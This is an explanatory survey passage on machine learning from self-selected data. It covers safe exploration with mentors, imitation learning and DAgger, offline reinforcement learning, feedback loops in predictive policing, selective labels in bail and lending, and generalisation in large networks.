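In their 2020 paper, Cohen and colleagues show that an agent that explores enough to be optimal everywhere ends up in disaster. They assume the true environment has no "heaven", a course of action whose value approaches the maximum of 1. Under this assumption, they prove that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent tries every computable course of action infinitely often in every recognisable kind of situation that keeps recurring.

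Suppose, for contradiction, that the agent tries some dangerous sequence of actions exactly five times and then never again. Consider an invented environment that matches the real one until the sixth attempt and gives the maximum reward forever after it. A program can describe this environment, so the agent would have to do well there too. But the environment fits everything the agent will ever see, so the agent never makes the sixth attempt there either and misses the maximum reward forever, which contradicts its optimality.

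If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, the chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is at most about 0.004%, and the chance of surviving infinitely many is zero. So with probability one, the agent either destroys itself or permanently loses the ability to do so. A real-world agent that lost this ability would also lose most of its others, so Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated. They prove a slightly weaker result for weakly asymptotically optimal agents. Their conclusion applies to Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq even if the environment contains a heaven.

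This proof uses an environment in which an untried action leads to endless reward, whereas Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior uses one in which it leads to endless punishment. Data collected without trying the action can't refute either possibility. AIXI must decide between such possibilities by their prior weights, but an agent that is optimal in every environment has to keep testing for the reward, however unlikely it is. Cohen and colleagues therefore consider it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when the risk seems too high. That defence is persuasive if the prior describes the risks well, but the same argument could be made for AIXI with a dogmatic prior.

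### Asking for help and assuming the worst

An agent can limit the danger by taking only actions that probably allow it to return to its current state. It can also leave exploration to someone who knows the environment better. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which sometimes lets a mentor choose its action, and does so more often when it expects to learn more from the result. Otherwise, it maximises expected reward under its current beliefs. In the limit, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers to the mentor falls to zero.

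The mentor need not be an expert, but the prior must give some weight to the mentor's actual policy, and the mentor must avoid the disasters the designers fear. A mentor who departs from π without harm would also show that a dogmatic prior is wrong. The guarantee holds only in the limit, so it doesn't rule out serious mistakes while the agent's beliefs are still poor. In a small environment with irreversible mistakes and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents. Kosoy had earlier studied a more cautious agent for environments with finitely many states. It takes an action in a state only after it has seen the mentor take that action there.

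In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) measure the risk of catastrophe directly, by making the payoff in each round the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The agent tries to maximise the product of these payoffs and can ask a mentor a limited number of questions. They prove that, in general, any algorithm either keeps asking for ever or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy comes from a class that can be learned in the ordinary setting, where there are no catastrophes, their algorithm asks less and less often, and its disadvantage compared with the mentor tends to zero.

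The product makes this goal demanding. A learner that loses 1% of the available reward per round would usually count as nearly optimal. If the 1% is instead a risk of catastrophe per round, the chance of surviving 10,000 rounds is about 2 in 10⁴⁴. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) therefore requires the total loss compared with the mentor to tend to zero, not only the average loss per round. It also shows how to reduce the problem of avoiding catastrophe to active learning, with the mentor's answers as the labels. By asking the mentor which action is right, the learner can get information about a dangerous action without anyone taking it.

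An agent can also be pessimistic and judge each action by the worst result that its plausible hypotheses predict. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) develops this idea for agents whose hypotheses are programs with limited time and memory. Pessimism suits environments with traps, but on its own it makes dogmatic behaviour more likely. AIXI obeys only if it gives the threatened punishment a high weight, while a pessimistic agent obeys as long as the threat remains plausible. A pessimistic lender would keep refusing the punctual tenants until someone else's records showed what happens when a bank lends to them.

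## Learning to act from recorded behaviour, from 2010

A learner often has only records of someone else's behaviour. A carmaker or a hospital may consider experiments too dangerous but have years of recordings of skilled drivers or doctors. The learner trains on these as passive data, but afterwards it has to act, and its actions may lead to situations that the recorded experts never got into.

### How errors compound

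In behaviour cloning, the learner treats each recorded situation as an example and the expert's action as its label, then fits a rule that predicts the action. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that using the rule to act breaks the i.i.d. assumption, because the rule's predictions determine which situations come next.

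Take a program that learns to steer from recordings of a careful driver. The recordings show a car in the middle of the lane, so they contain little about how to get back from the verge. Suppose that on the driver's own journeys the program would choose a different action on a fraction ε of steps, and that each step costs between 0 and 1. Over T steps, the chance of at least one mistake is at most Tε. Until the first mistake, the program does exactly what the driver would have done. Afterwards it may be lost and pay the full cost on every remaining step, of which there are at most T. The expected extra cost is therefore at most

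Tε · T = T²ε.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved this bound and gave an example in which the extra cost does grow with T².

With an error rate of 0.1% and a journey of 100 steps, the bound is 10. A program that is equally likely to make its first mistake at any step, and never recovers, would be off the road for about 4.9 steps on average. One that recovered at once would be off the road for 0.1. Doubling the length of the journey would roughly quadruple the average for the program that never recovers and double it for the one that recovers at once.

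### Corrections on the learner's own path

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It first trains a policy on the expert's recordings. Then it lets that policy drive while the expert notes what they would have done in each situation the policy reaches. DAgger adds these labelled examples to the data, retrains on everything collected so far and repeats. The final data therefore include examples of how the expert would steer off the verge.

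The guarantee depends on a number u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Imagine a journey on which the expert drives throughout, and hand it over to the learner one step at a time. Each handover changes the cost only if the learner's action differs from the expert's, and then by at most u. If the learner errs on a fraction ε of the steps on its own path, T handovers add at most

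uTε.

With u = 3 and the same error rate and length as before, this is 0.3. Ross and colleagues prove that DAgger finds a policy with a bound of this form, plus a constant, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT. In their tests, DAgger did better than earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and at playing *Super Mario Bros.*

The bound is an improvement only if the expert can recover quickly. Beside a cliff, one wrong action may ruin the rest of the journey, so u is about T and the bound is again T²ε. The two methods also measure ε on different paths. Behaviour cloning uses the expert's path, while DAgger uses the learner's own, where situations may be stranger and the expert's actions harder to predict. DAgger also requires letting a partly trained policy drive.

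### When the learner can represent the expert's rule

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) found that behaviour cloning is often less fragile than the T² bound suggests. The Occam bound can show why in the simplest case. Suppose a 100-bit rule reproduces every action in 10,000 recorded journeys of 100 steps. Picking one random step from each journey gives 10,000 independent examples, so with 99% confidence the rule's error rate on the driver's path is at most 0.74%. Multiplying that rate by T² gives a nearly useless bound on the extra cost, 74 out of a possible 100.

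If each example is a whole journey, the same calculation gives the rule at most a 0.74% chance of departing from the driver *anywhere* on a new journey. Its extra cost is zero if it never departs and at most 100 if it does, so the expected extra cost is at most 0.74. The first calculation allowed for a rule that makes mistakes on 0.74% of steps, scattered evenly. Such a rule would go wrong on about half of all journeys, and 10,000 recordings would have revealed its mistakes.

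Foster and colleagues prove a more general version for learners that minimise log loss. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and one of the learner's policies matches the expert exactly, the loss grows in proportion to T rather than T². They also assume the learner uses the same rule at every step. A separate 100-bit rule for each of 100 steps would take 10,000 bits and raise the bound from 0.74 to about 69.

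Under these assumptions, they prove that no DAgger-type method can improve on behaviour cloning in general, even where mistakes are easy to correct. For experts who vary their actions at random, growth with T² can be unavoidable. Their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game agree with the theory: after they rescaled rewards for task length, cloned policies did no worse on longer tasks than on short ones.

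This result narrows the case for corrections but does not remove it. If no available rule matches the expert exactly, every candidate makes some mistakes on the expert's path, and more recordings cannot expose them all. An unavoidable error rate of 0.1% would still cause at least one mistake in about 63% of journeys of 1,000 steps. Foster and colleagues expect that the instability that engineers report is real, and that current theory is too coarse to explain it.

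### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

A learner may also be unable to match the expert because the expert knows something the records leave out. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, illustrate this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The expert has been told which box holds the prize and opens it every time. A model trained on the records learns, correctly, that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

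Suppose the model now takes the expert's place without being told where the prize is. It picks a box at random, as its predictions suggest. If it treats this choice like any other entry in the records, where the expert knew the prize's location, it assigns probability 1 to the prize being in that box, although the true probability is one half.

The error comes from using Bayes' rule on the wrong quantity. Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o the outcome. For an expert's action, the updated weight is proportional to

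P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a).

For an action that the model chose without knowing θ, the middle factor has to go:

P(θ) · P(o | θ, a).

The model can learn about the world from the effects of its action, but not from the fact that it chose that action. In causal terms, the model should treat its own action as an intervention.

A second example shows how much harm the extra factor can do. An expert plays a slot machine with five arms, picking the best one 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The best arm pays out with probability 75%, the others with 25%. A model of this expert tries arm 3 and wins nothing, which should reduce its belief that arm 3 is best from 20% to about 8%. But the model also treats its own choice as evidence, as if the expert had made it. The expert would choose arm 3 six times as often if it were the best, so the choice multiplies the odds that arm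 3 is best by six, while the failure divides them by three. The odds double, and the belief rises to 33%. Each further failure on arm 3 doubles the odds again.

Ortega and colleagues show three runs for each method. Two of the three models that counted their own actions as evidence settled on a wrong arm within 20 rounds. All three that treated their actions as interventions ended up mostly choosing the best arm. The second method amounts to Thompson sampling.

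This failure differs from incomplete learning, in which Rothschild's seller reasons correctly but stops collecting evidence. The model here keeps collecting evidence against its belief but draws the wrong conclusion from it. A larger model or more recordings would not help, because the model already describes the expert correctly.

To train a model that avoids the error, Ortega and colleagues let the learner act and then ask the expert what he or she would have done at that point. DAgger also uses expert answers of this kind, but for a different reason. A DAgger learner that could predict the expert perfectly would gain little from the answers, while the learner in Ortega and colleagues' method needs them however good its predictions are.

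Recordings cannot generally supply these answers. If the learner's first action differs from the one in a recording, the rest of that recording no longer applies. Another recording that begins with the learner's action may come from a case where the prize was elsewhere. The learner then needs assumptions about what the expert knew. The problem is negligible when the observations reveal the hidden fact, for example if the frog croaks.

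### The price of collecting data passively

A learner that also has records of rewards can try to do better than the people who produced them. Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, ask how many records this takes if someone must fix the policy that collects the data in advance, without knowing the environment. A regulator might insist on this so that it can approve the policy before anyone uses it. The environment has S states, with A actions in each, and an episode lasts H steps. To find a policy within ε of the best total reward, the learner needs at least on the order of

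A^min(S−1, H) / ε²

episodes, even with the best choice of collecting policy. In this formula, ε is the permitted loss of reward, not an error rate.

The proof uses an environment that works like a combination lock, with states arranged in a chain. In each state, one action leads to the next state and every other action leads to a dead end. Only the right action in the last state of the chain gives a reward, which is noisy and may be good or bad on average. With A = 4, S = 11 and H = 20, one state is the dead end and the other ten form the chain. A policy that picks actions at random gets all ten right with probability (1/4)¹⁰, or once in 1,048,576 episodes on average.

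The exponent is therefore the number of right choices in a row needed to reach the informative reward. If episodes lasted only five steps, a longer chain would not matter, and the factor would fall to 4⁵ = 1,024. The division by ε² is there because the reward is noisy, so the learner has to reach the end of the chain many times to measure a small average. A collecting policy that favours some actions does worse in the worst case, because the right actions may be those it takes least often.

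An active learner could open the same lock quickly. It tries actions in the first state until one leads to the second, repeats that action in every later episode, and searches each new state the same way. Reaching the tenth state takes at most 27 failed episodes, three for each of the nine states before it. The learner can spend its remaining episodes comparing the four actions in the tenth state.

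In bandit problems, where an action has no effect on what the learner faces next, passive collection is about as good as active collection. The lender has a bandit problem. If it approved a random share of the steady rent payers, with the share set in advance, it would learn about as much as from a trial it adjusted along the way. But in the lock, even a policy that gives every action a fair chance almost never reaches the state that matters.

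Xiao and colleagues confirm that reaching the states is the obstacle. If a simulator lets the collector start in any state, the exponential factor disappears, and the number of samples needed grows roughly with the number of state-action pairs (44 here) times a power of the horizon. Starting from a good policy doesn't remove the factor, because improving on that policy may require opening a lock that it never opens.

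These are worst cases, and few real tasks resemble a combination lock. Xiao and colleagues note that learning from records remains feasible if either the number of states or the horizon is small. They also warn against drawing broad conclusions from published successes. These almost always use data from a noisy version of a nearly optimal policy, so the data already contain most of the right actions.

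### Two networks, one stream of data

If learning from passive data fails only because the data miss important situations, a learner should do well on data from which another learner has already learned the task. Held and Hein (1963) coupled pairs of young animals so that both saw the same things but only one controlled the movement. Only the animal in control developed normal vision. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) adapts this experiment to neural networks that learn Atari games.

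Each network estimates how much future reward each available action will lead to, and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. In the basic "tandem" design, an active network plays and learns from its own play. A passive network with the same architecture but different random starting weights trains on the same batches of data in the same order. Researchers measure the passive network's skill by letting it play, but it never learns from these games.

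The passive network usually did much worse. After 100 million steps of training, the two networks gave different actions the highest value in more than 75% of the states in the data, averaged over 57 games. In about 12 of the games, the passive network greatly overestimated some values, and the overestimates grew during training.

In the "forked" design, Ostrovski and colleagues trained a network, copied it, and froze the original, which kept playing to produce data. The copy continued to train on that data. Although it started out as skilled as the original and only had to keep that skill, its performance collapsed in all but the easiest games.

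One possible cause was bootstrapping, which means training a network towards targets that contain its own estimates. This can amplify errors. Ostrovski and colleagues tested bootstrapping and several other possible causes.

| Change to the experiment | Effect on the gap between the networks |
|---|---|
| Passive network trains towards the active network's targets | slightly smaller |
| Active network takes more random actions | smaller |
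| Game sometimes ignores an action and repeats the previous one | little change |
| Passive network draws on a larger store of past play | somewhat smaller, but mostly delayed |
| Passive network trains more on the same data | larger |
| 10–20% of the training data come from the passive network's own play | much smaller |
| Half come from its own play | none |

Borrowed targets stopped the overestimates but left most of the gap, so bootstrapping made the problem worse but did not cause it. In a further test without bootstrapping, the forked copy used ordinary supervised learning to predict the rewards that actually followed each recorded action. Its predictions became accurate on the data, but its play still collapsed. A frozen player rarely takes actions it rates poorly, so the data contain few examples of them. The copy's estimates for those actions drifted, and when one drifted too high,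 the copy took that action.

When an active network overestimates an action, it tries the action, receives less than it predicted, and corrects the estimate, as the overly optimistic lender does. A passive network can make the same overestimate, but it doesn't act on it and so never gets the result that would correct it. This explains why training the passive network on a modest share of its own play helps so much.

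Network architecture also affects how well the passive network performs. It played as well as the active network when the two shared their first four layers, trained only by the active network, and the passive network trained only its own last layer. On CartPole, a simple pole-balancing task, the gap between the two was smaller for wider networks and larger for deeper ones. Ostrovski and colleagues speculate that deeper networks favour simpler functions and so generalise too freely to actions that are rare in their training data. If they are right, a preference for simplicity can contribute to the failure when the data leave out alternative actions.

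Ostrovski and colleagues conjecture that this kind of learning is unstable on almost any fixed data distribution. Their experiments support a narrower claim about one family of algorithms with a store of one million recent steps. Other researchers had trained good players offline from a full record of 200 million frames, and Ostrovski and colleagues attribute the difference in results to the size and variety of the data.

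### Learning to experiment from records

Passive records can also contain experiments. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network by behaviour cloning on an expert. In each episode, the expert faced a new system of five variables, A to E, and first changed each variable in turn to see its effects. The expert was then told to make one variable as large as possible, and took the best action given the results.

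D never influenced E in the training data, even indirectly, but was the main influence on E in the tests. The network ran the experiments, found the new link and used it to earn close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's strategy more closely than they matched simple rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value or relying on correlations. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered, and the network ran the right experiments even on combinations it had never seen in training.

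This doesn't contradict the example of the prize and the frog, in which the expert had private knowledge and the learner mistook its own guesses for signs of that knowledge. Here, the expert began each episode knowing no more than the learner would, and acted only on results that the records also contained. The systems were also easy to explore, since five actions uncovered everything, whereas the combination lock required ten right choices in a row.

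The data therefore had to show an expert intervening in many systems, the results, and later actions that used those results. The network also had to be able to intervene in a new system itself, not just watch it. A lender could learn to run trials from the records of a bank that tried small loans in many new markets and then expanded where borrowers repaid, but not from those of a bank that lent only to its established customers.

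Harder tasks required explanations as well. In one, the network saw images of objects that differed in colour, shape and texture, and had to find out by experiment which one determined the reward. It learned and generalised much better if it also had to predict sentences explaining what each experiment had shown. In a text version of the task, a language model with 70 billion parameters, trained only to predict text, received four worked examples in its prompt. The rewarded feature in these examples was always one of the same two, and the model then had to find out by experiment that the third was now rewarded. It succeeded only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning, and most reliably with both.

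Lampinen and colleagues expect language models that also receive interactive training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, to develop more robust strategies, and they do not claim that passive learning is as good as active learning. Their systems were small, with no feedback between variables and few possible experiments. Whether the same approach works where an experiment takes many steps, or where its designer must first think of the variables, remains open.

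## Deployed systems that select their own evidence, from 2016

A police force that sends patrols where a model predicts crime will record more crime there, because its officers are present to see it. A model can also change the outcomes themselves, not just which ones are recorded. If a hospital withholds treatment from patients whom a model predicts will die, more of them will die. In both cases, the records can match the predictions of a model that is wrong.

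### Drug arrests in Oakland

Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated the policing problem in *To predict and serve?* (2016), using police records from Oakland, California. They ran the published algorithm of PredPol, a company that sold crime predictions to police departments. After each recorded crime, the algorithm temporarily raises the predicted crime rate nearby, much as earthquake models do for aftershocks. It then flags the areas with the highest predicted rates for extra patrols.

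Lum and Isaac needed to check the predictions against a measure of crime that did not come from the police. They chose drug crime because a national health survey covers drug use, and they combined the survey data with a model of Oakland's population. By this estimate, the rate of drug use varied little across the city. But drug arrests clustered in two areas with mostly poor and non-white residents. These areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them. Using these records, the algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although both groups used drugs at similar rates.

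In a second simulation, Lum and Isaac added feedback. Whenever the algorithm flagged an area, they raised the number of crimes recorded there by 20% and included the extra crimes in the data for later predictions. The predicted gap between flagged areas and the rest grew larger than it did without the extra crimes. Because the 20% was an assumption, this simulation shows the direction of the effect but not its size in Oakland.

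The algorithm relies on the short rule that crime happens where the police have recorded it. A longer rule would give each district its own recording rate. Ten recorded crimes could mean that a district had ten crimes and all were recorded, or that it had 100 and 10% were recorded. A simplicity prior favours a single recording rate for the whole city. The algorithm therefore treats streets with few patrols and few records as safe, and the patrols that could check this go elsewhere.

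PredPol objected that it does not predict drug crime. According to Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, it leaves drug crime out because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. Lum replied in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the human rights research group HRDAG, that she and Isaac had picked drug crime because they could check it against other data. She added that the feedback result does not depend on the survey, because extra crimes found by patrols would make even a representative set of records unrepresentative. Her reply is convincing for offences that officers discover on patrol, but weaker for burglary and car theft, which the police mostly hear about from victims.

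### Two districts with equal crime

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues studied the loop mathematically in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017). In their model, one officer visits district A or district B each day, choosing at random with probabilities proportional to the crimes recorded so far in each. The officer adds any crime discovered to the visited district's count.

Suppose the districts have equal crime rates, but A starts with two recorded crimes and B with one, so the officer goes to A with probability 2/3. Only discoveries change the counts, and the first two can turn out as follows.

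| Where the officer finds the two crimes | Probability | Counts afterwards, A to B | A's share of patrols |
|---|---|---|---|
| both in A | 1/2 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| one in each | 1/3 | 3 to 2 | 60% |
| both in B | 1/6 | 2 to 3 | 40% |

On average, A's share is still two thirds, and it has no tendency to move towards the correct value of one half. Ensign and colleagues use a known theorem to show that the share converges to a random value whose distribution depends only on the starting counts. With counts of 2 and 1, A ends up with more than half of the patrols three times out of four, and with more than 90% about one time in five. With counts of 200 and 100, A's final share falls between about 61% and 72% in 95% of cases. The starting counts act as a prior whose influence doesn't fade as data accumulate. If the officer instead tossed a fair coin each day to decide where to patrol, the records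 would eventually show equal crime rates.

A second theorem covers unequal rates. If 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B uncover a crime, B's share of patrols converges to 100%, although a share proportional to crime would be about 52%. Convergence can be extremely slow. In this model, B's count grows roughly as A's count to the power of 1.1, so if each district starts with 100 records, B would typically need trillions of recorded crimes to reach even 90% of the patrols.

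The loop runs faster when districts' incident rates differ more and when old records are deleted sooner. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland districts with 3.69 and 2.82 estimated drug incidents a day, and gave each record a 1% chance of deletion per round. Over 1,000 simulated days, the model moved towards sending every patrol to the first district, although that district had 56.7% of the estimated incidents.

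Crimes that residents report slow the feedback loop, because they are recorded even where police don't patrol. If reported and discovered crimes count equally and reports match the true crime rates, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives B a long-run share of 53.6% in the example with rates of 10% and 11%, slightly above the correct 52.4%. But residents of some districts report a smaller share of crimes than others. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, by Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), describes earlier work by Akpinar and colleagues, who simulated crime in Bogotá. Their models predicted fewer hot spots in districts where victims reported less, whatever the true crime rate, even though the simulation included no feedback from patrols.

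### Discounting the crimes that patrols find

Ensign and colleagues correct the loop by discarding some of the discovered crimes. The more likely a patrol was to visit a district, the more of its discoveries they discard. In the two-district example, A gets two thirds of the visits, so they keep only one third of the crimes found there. B gets one third of the visits, and they keep two thirds of its crimes. For visiting probabilities p and 1 − p and crime rates λ_A and λ_B, the expected additions to the records are

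A: p · λ_A · (1 − p),

B: (1 − p) · λ_B · p.

The factor p(1 − p) is the same for both, so new records arrive in proportion to the crime rates. In the example, A's share of patrols therefore moves towards one half. Reported crimes need no such discount because they do not depend on where the patrol went.

This correction is related to the importance weights used in active learning, which count a label more heavily if the learner was unlikely to request it. When Ensign and colleagues applied the correction to PredPol's algorithm in 300 simulations of one year, the patrol shares fluctuated around the correct values. Without it, the shares varied widely and did not settle around those values.

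Their simulation chose each day's district at random, so both districts always had some chance of a visit. PredPol in normal use flags the areas with the highest scores, so an area it never flags has no discovered crimes to reweight.

### Evidence from police departments

Field data are less clear than the simulations. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between 2011 and 2013. Each day, officers received a map of 20 small target areas chosen by either PredPol's algorithm or a human analyst, and officers did not know which. The ethnic mix of arrests did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. About twice as many arrests were made inside the target areas on algorithm days, but those areas also had more crime, so arrests per crime were about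 the same in two divisions and lower in the third.

Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol, but the comparison is hard to dismiss because the maps were chosen at random. However, the trial compared two ways of picking hot spots, so it could not detect a bias they shared. Because the maps alternated from day to day, it also could not measure an effect that builds up over months as an algorithm trains on the results of its own patrols.

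Reporters at The Markup (2021) obtained 5.9 million PredPol predictions for 38 American cities and counties. PredPol predicted crime more often in neighbourhoods with more Black, Latino and poor residents. But in the 11 departments that supplied arrest records, arrests in the predicted areas were as frequent on days without a prediction as on days with one. Almost every department refused to show whether officers had followed the predictions. If officers ignored them, the predictions could not have affected later records. The data therefore show that the predictions were skewed, but not that they created a feedback loop.

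*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) found stronger evidence that predictions affect what happens on the street. In November 2019, a large American jurisdiction added burglaries to the crimes that PredPol used, which changed the areas it sent to officers. The software kept computing the old areas but did not send them out. Jabri could then compare places of similar predicted risk that did and did not appear on officers' maps, which gave rare evidence of what would have happened if the software had chosen different areas.

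Appearing on the map reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 crimes per 1,000 target areas, with no sign that the crime moved to neighbouring areas. Evidence that recorded traffic incidents rose was weaker. Racial disparities in arrests widened for traffic incidents and serious violent crime. Jabri concludes that the direction of the feedback loop depends on the type of crime. A patrol that finds traffic offences adds records, which leads to more patrols in the same area, while a patrol that deters theft reduces the records, so later patrols go elsewhere.

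Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore to compare predictive policing with traditional hot-spot policing, which sends officers to places with many past crimes. Both developed feedback loops. Predictive policing was more accurate and on average less biased over the 300 days, but its bias grew faster. With some methods and training data, the loop sent more officers to white neighbourhoods, unlike in Oakland.

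Researchers also disagree about what causes the loop. Semsar and colleagues discuss a 2022 study in which Chapman and colleagues ran PredPol on invented crimes scattered at random. Clear hot spots appeared after 48 simulated days, but not when the researchers removed the feedback. Chapman and colleagues blamed the hot spots on assumptions built into the model. Semsar and colleagues reply that the simulation sent police to only ten areas, which might create hot spots under any model.

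### Bail, loans and missing outcomes

A court must release a defendant to learn whether that person would miss a hearing or commit a new crime. Lenders face the same problem, known as selective labels. Judges may also know things that the files omit. Suppose that 100 defendants have identical files, and a judge detains 20 of them because they seem agitated. If released, 60% of these 20 would reoffend, compared with 10% of the other 80. A model trained only on the released defendants would predict a 10% risk for anyone with this file. If the court followed the model and released all 100 defendants, 20 would reoffend instead of the predicted 10.

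The model's short rule treats defendants with the same file as equally risky. A longer rule would also account for the judge's private reasons, but both rules fit the outcomes of released defendants equally well. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) therefore stress that researchers need unbiased estimates of what would have happened under different decisions. They also found signs that judges react to noise as if it were useful information, so a judge's private reasons may not be good.

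Differences between judges can partly fill the gap. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) introduces a method called contraction, which starts from the decisions of a lenient judge. Suppose this judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, while a stricter judge releases 70 of another 100. If the court assigns cases at random, the two groups should be similar. To test a model at the stricter judge's release rate, researchers take the 90 defendants the lenient judge released and exclude the 20 with the highest predicted risk, as if the model had detained them. If 9 of the remaining 70 reoffended, compared with 12 of the 70 the stricter judge released, the model did better at the same release rate.

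This comparison uses only recorded outcomes, and the paper applies it to real data from criminal justice, health care and insurance. The comparison cannot test a model that releases more people than the most lenient judge, because nobody knows how the 10 defendants whom even that judge detained would have behaved if released.

Agreement between decision-makers is harder to use. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* warns that standard corrections for biased samples often fail here, even when the records contain everything the decision-makers knew. It proposes adding data based on cases where experts consistently agree, which is useful if the experts are right. But if every lender refuses punctual tenants without a credit history, treating that agreement as evidence of default would add the lenders' shared assumption to the data as if it were an observed outcome.

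Valdrighi and colleagues give an example of how badly a simple rule can extend to unrecorded cases. Every applicant in it would repay. One in ten has the feature x = 1, and the rest have x = −1. The model estimates the chance of repayment as

1 / (1 + e^(−θx)),

where θ lies between 0 and a fixed maximum. With any positive θ, the lender accepts only applicants with x = 1. They all repay, so retraining on their records raises θ to its maximum. If the maximum is 3, the model gives these applicants a 95% chance of repaying and gives everyone else 5%. The model has only one number to adjust, so the more confident it is about the people it accepts, the more pessimistic it becomes about those it refuses. With complete records, the best θ would be 0, which treats both groups alike.

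As a remedy, they keep the refused applicants in the training data and assume the worst about them, within a range of repayment rates that outside knowledge supports. For a standard model of this kind, they prove a limit on how far the model can be, after one round of retraining, from one trained on complete records. The limit shrinks as the lender refuses fewer people and as the ranges for those people narrow. In a lending simulation, the method's results were close to those of retraining with complete records. But without outside knowledge, the range is 0% to 100% and the guarantee is weak.

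Methods for evaluating such decisions are still developing. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes recent work by Ben-Michael and colleagues, who clarified and improved the usual shortcuts for handling selective labels and tested their methods in a real criminal justice setting.

### Predictions that change the outcome

A hospital may record every patient's outcome and still draw the wrong conclusion if its model influences treatment. Suppose the hospital treats 200 patients intensively. Of the 100 with a certain finding on their scans, 40 survive, compared with 90 of the 100 without it. A model learns these rates. The hospital then reserves intensive treatment for patients whom the model gives at least a 50% chance of survival, and only 5 of the next 100 patients with the finding survive.

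The new policy causes 35 more deaths, but the model appears to perform better. The chance that it ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, counting ties as half, rises from 0.77 to 0.93. Its prediction of 40% survival is now too high, but retraining on the new records lowers it to 5%. The model is then accurate for both groups, and the 5% prediction appears to justify withholding treatment.

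The short rule is that patients with this finding nearly always die, and the longer rule is that they nearly always die unless they receive intensive treatment. Once the hospital stops giving them that treatment, both rules fit every new record. The old records could distinguish the rules, but only if the hospital keeps those records and the model accounts for treatment.

A helpful prediction can instead lower measured accuracy. Valdrighi and colleagues mention a high-risk prediction that prompts early treatment and helps prevent the disease. If a model predicts an 80% risk and treatment lowers it to 10%, the model will appear to have greatly overestimated the risk. A model retrained without information about treatment would then label these patients as low-risk, and the hospital might stop treating them. A change in accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the model is helping or harming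 patients. To find out, the hospital has to compare how similar patients fare with and without the model's advice.

Recommendations can also make themselves come true. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, considers a platform that predicts how long people will watch a video and gives more prominence to videos with high predictions. In this model, the average watch time is

(the video's own appeal) + β · (predicted watch time),

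where β measures how strongly the prediction affects viewing. Suppose that the video's own appeal is worth 4 minutes and β is 0.5. A prediction of 8 minutes is then exactly right, because 4 + 0.5 × 8 = 8, but half of that time comes from the promotion. The simpler rule, that people watch for 8 minutes because of the video itself, fits the records just as well.

Changes in the platform's predictions can reveal the difference. If it first predicts 4 minutes, people watch for 6. After retraining, it predicts 6 and they watch for 7. The prediction rose by 2 minutes and the watch time by 1, so β is 0.5. Hardt proves that two rounds of retraining are enough to find β in this model, provided that β and the video's appeal stay the same and the prediction changes between rounds. Under some conditions, retraining settles on a fixed prediction, here 8 minutes. The predictions then stop changing, so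 they no longer reveal β.

Google Flu Trends, which estimated the number of flu cases from people's searches, may be an example from practice. It consistently overestimated cases from 2011 to 2014. Lum and Isaac report that many people blame changes to Google's search suggestions, which began to offer flu-related searches to people who did not have flu. A rule that linked such searches to illness would have counted these people as cases. Counts of actual flu cases revealed the error because they did not depend on what Google suggested.

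## Why large neural networks generalise, from 2017

The Occam bound keeps a rule's future errors close to its training errors if the rule is short or comes from a small class. Large neural networks seem to meet neither condition. A network computes its answers using adjustable numbers called weights. It is usually trained by stochastic gradient descent, which changes the weights a little at a time to reduce the error on a few examples. Large networks often have far more weights than training examples. According to classical theory, a model this flexible should overfit, but large networks often predict well on new data.

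### Fitting random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed how flexible these networks are in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), which they presented at a conference in 2017. They took CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks, and replaced every training label with a random one, so that there was no pattern to learn. Networks with the same design and training settings as those trained on the true labels still memorised the random ones, and training took at most a few times longer.

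The results below are for one network with about 1.6 million weights. The two aids are random cropping of the images and weight decay, which penalises large weights.

| Training labels | Aids | Correct on training images | Correct on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | both | 100% | 89.05% |
| true | neither | 100% | 85.75% |
| random | neither | 100% | 9.78% |

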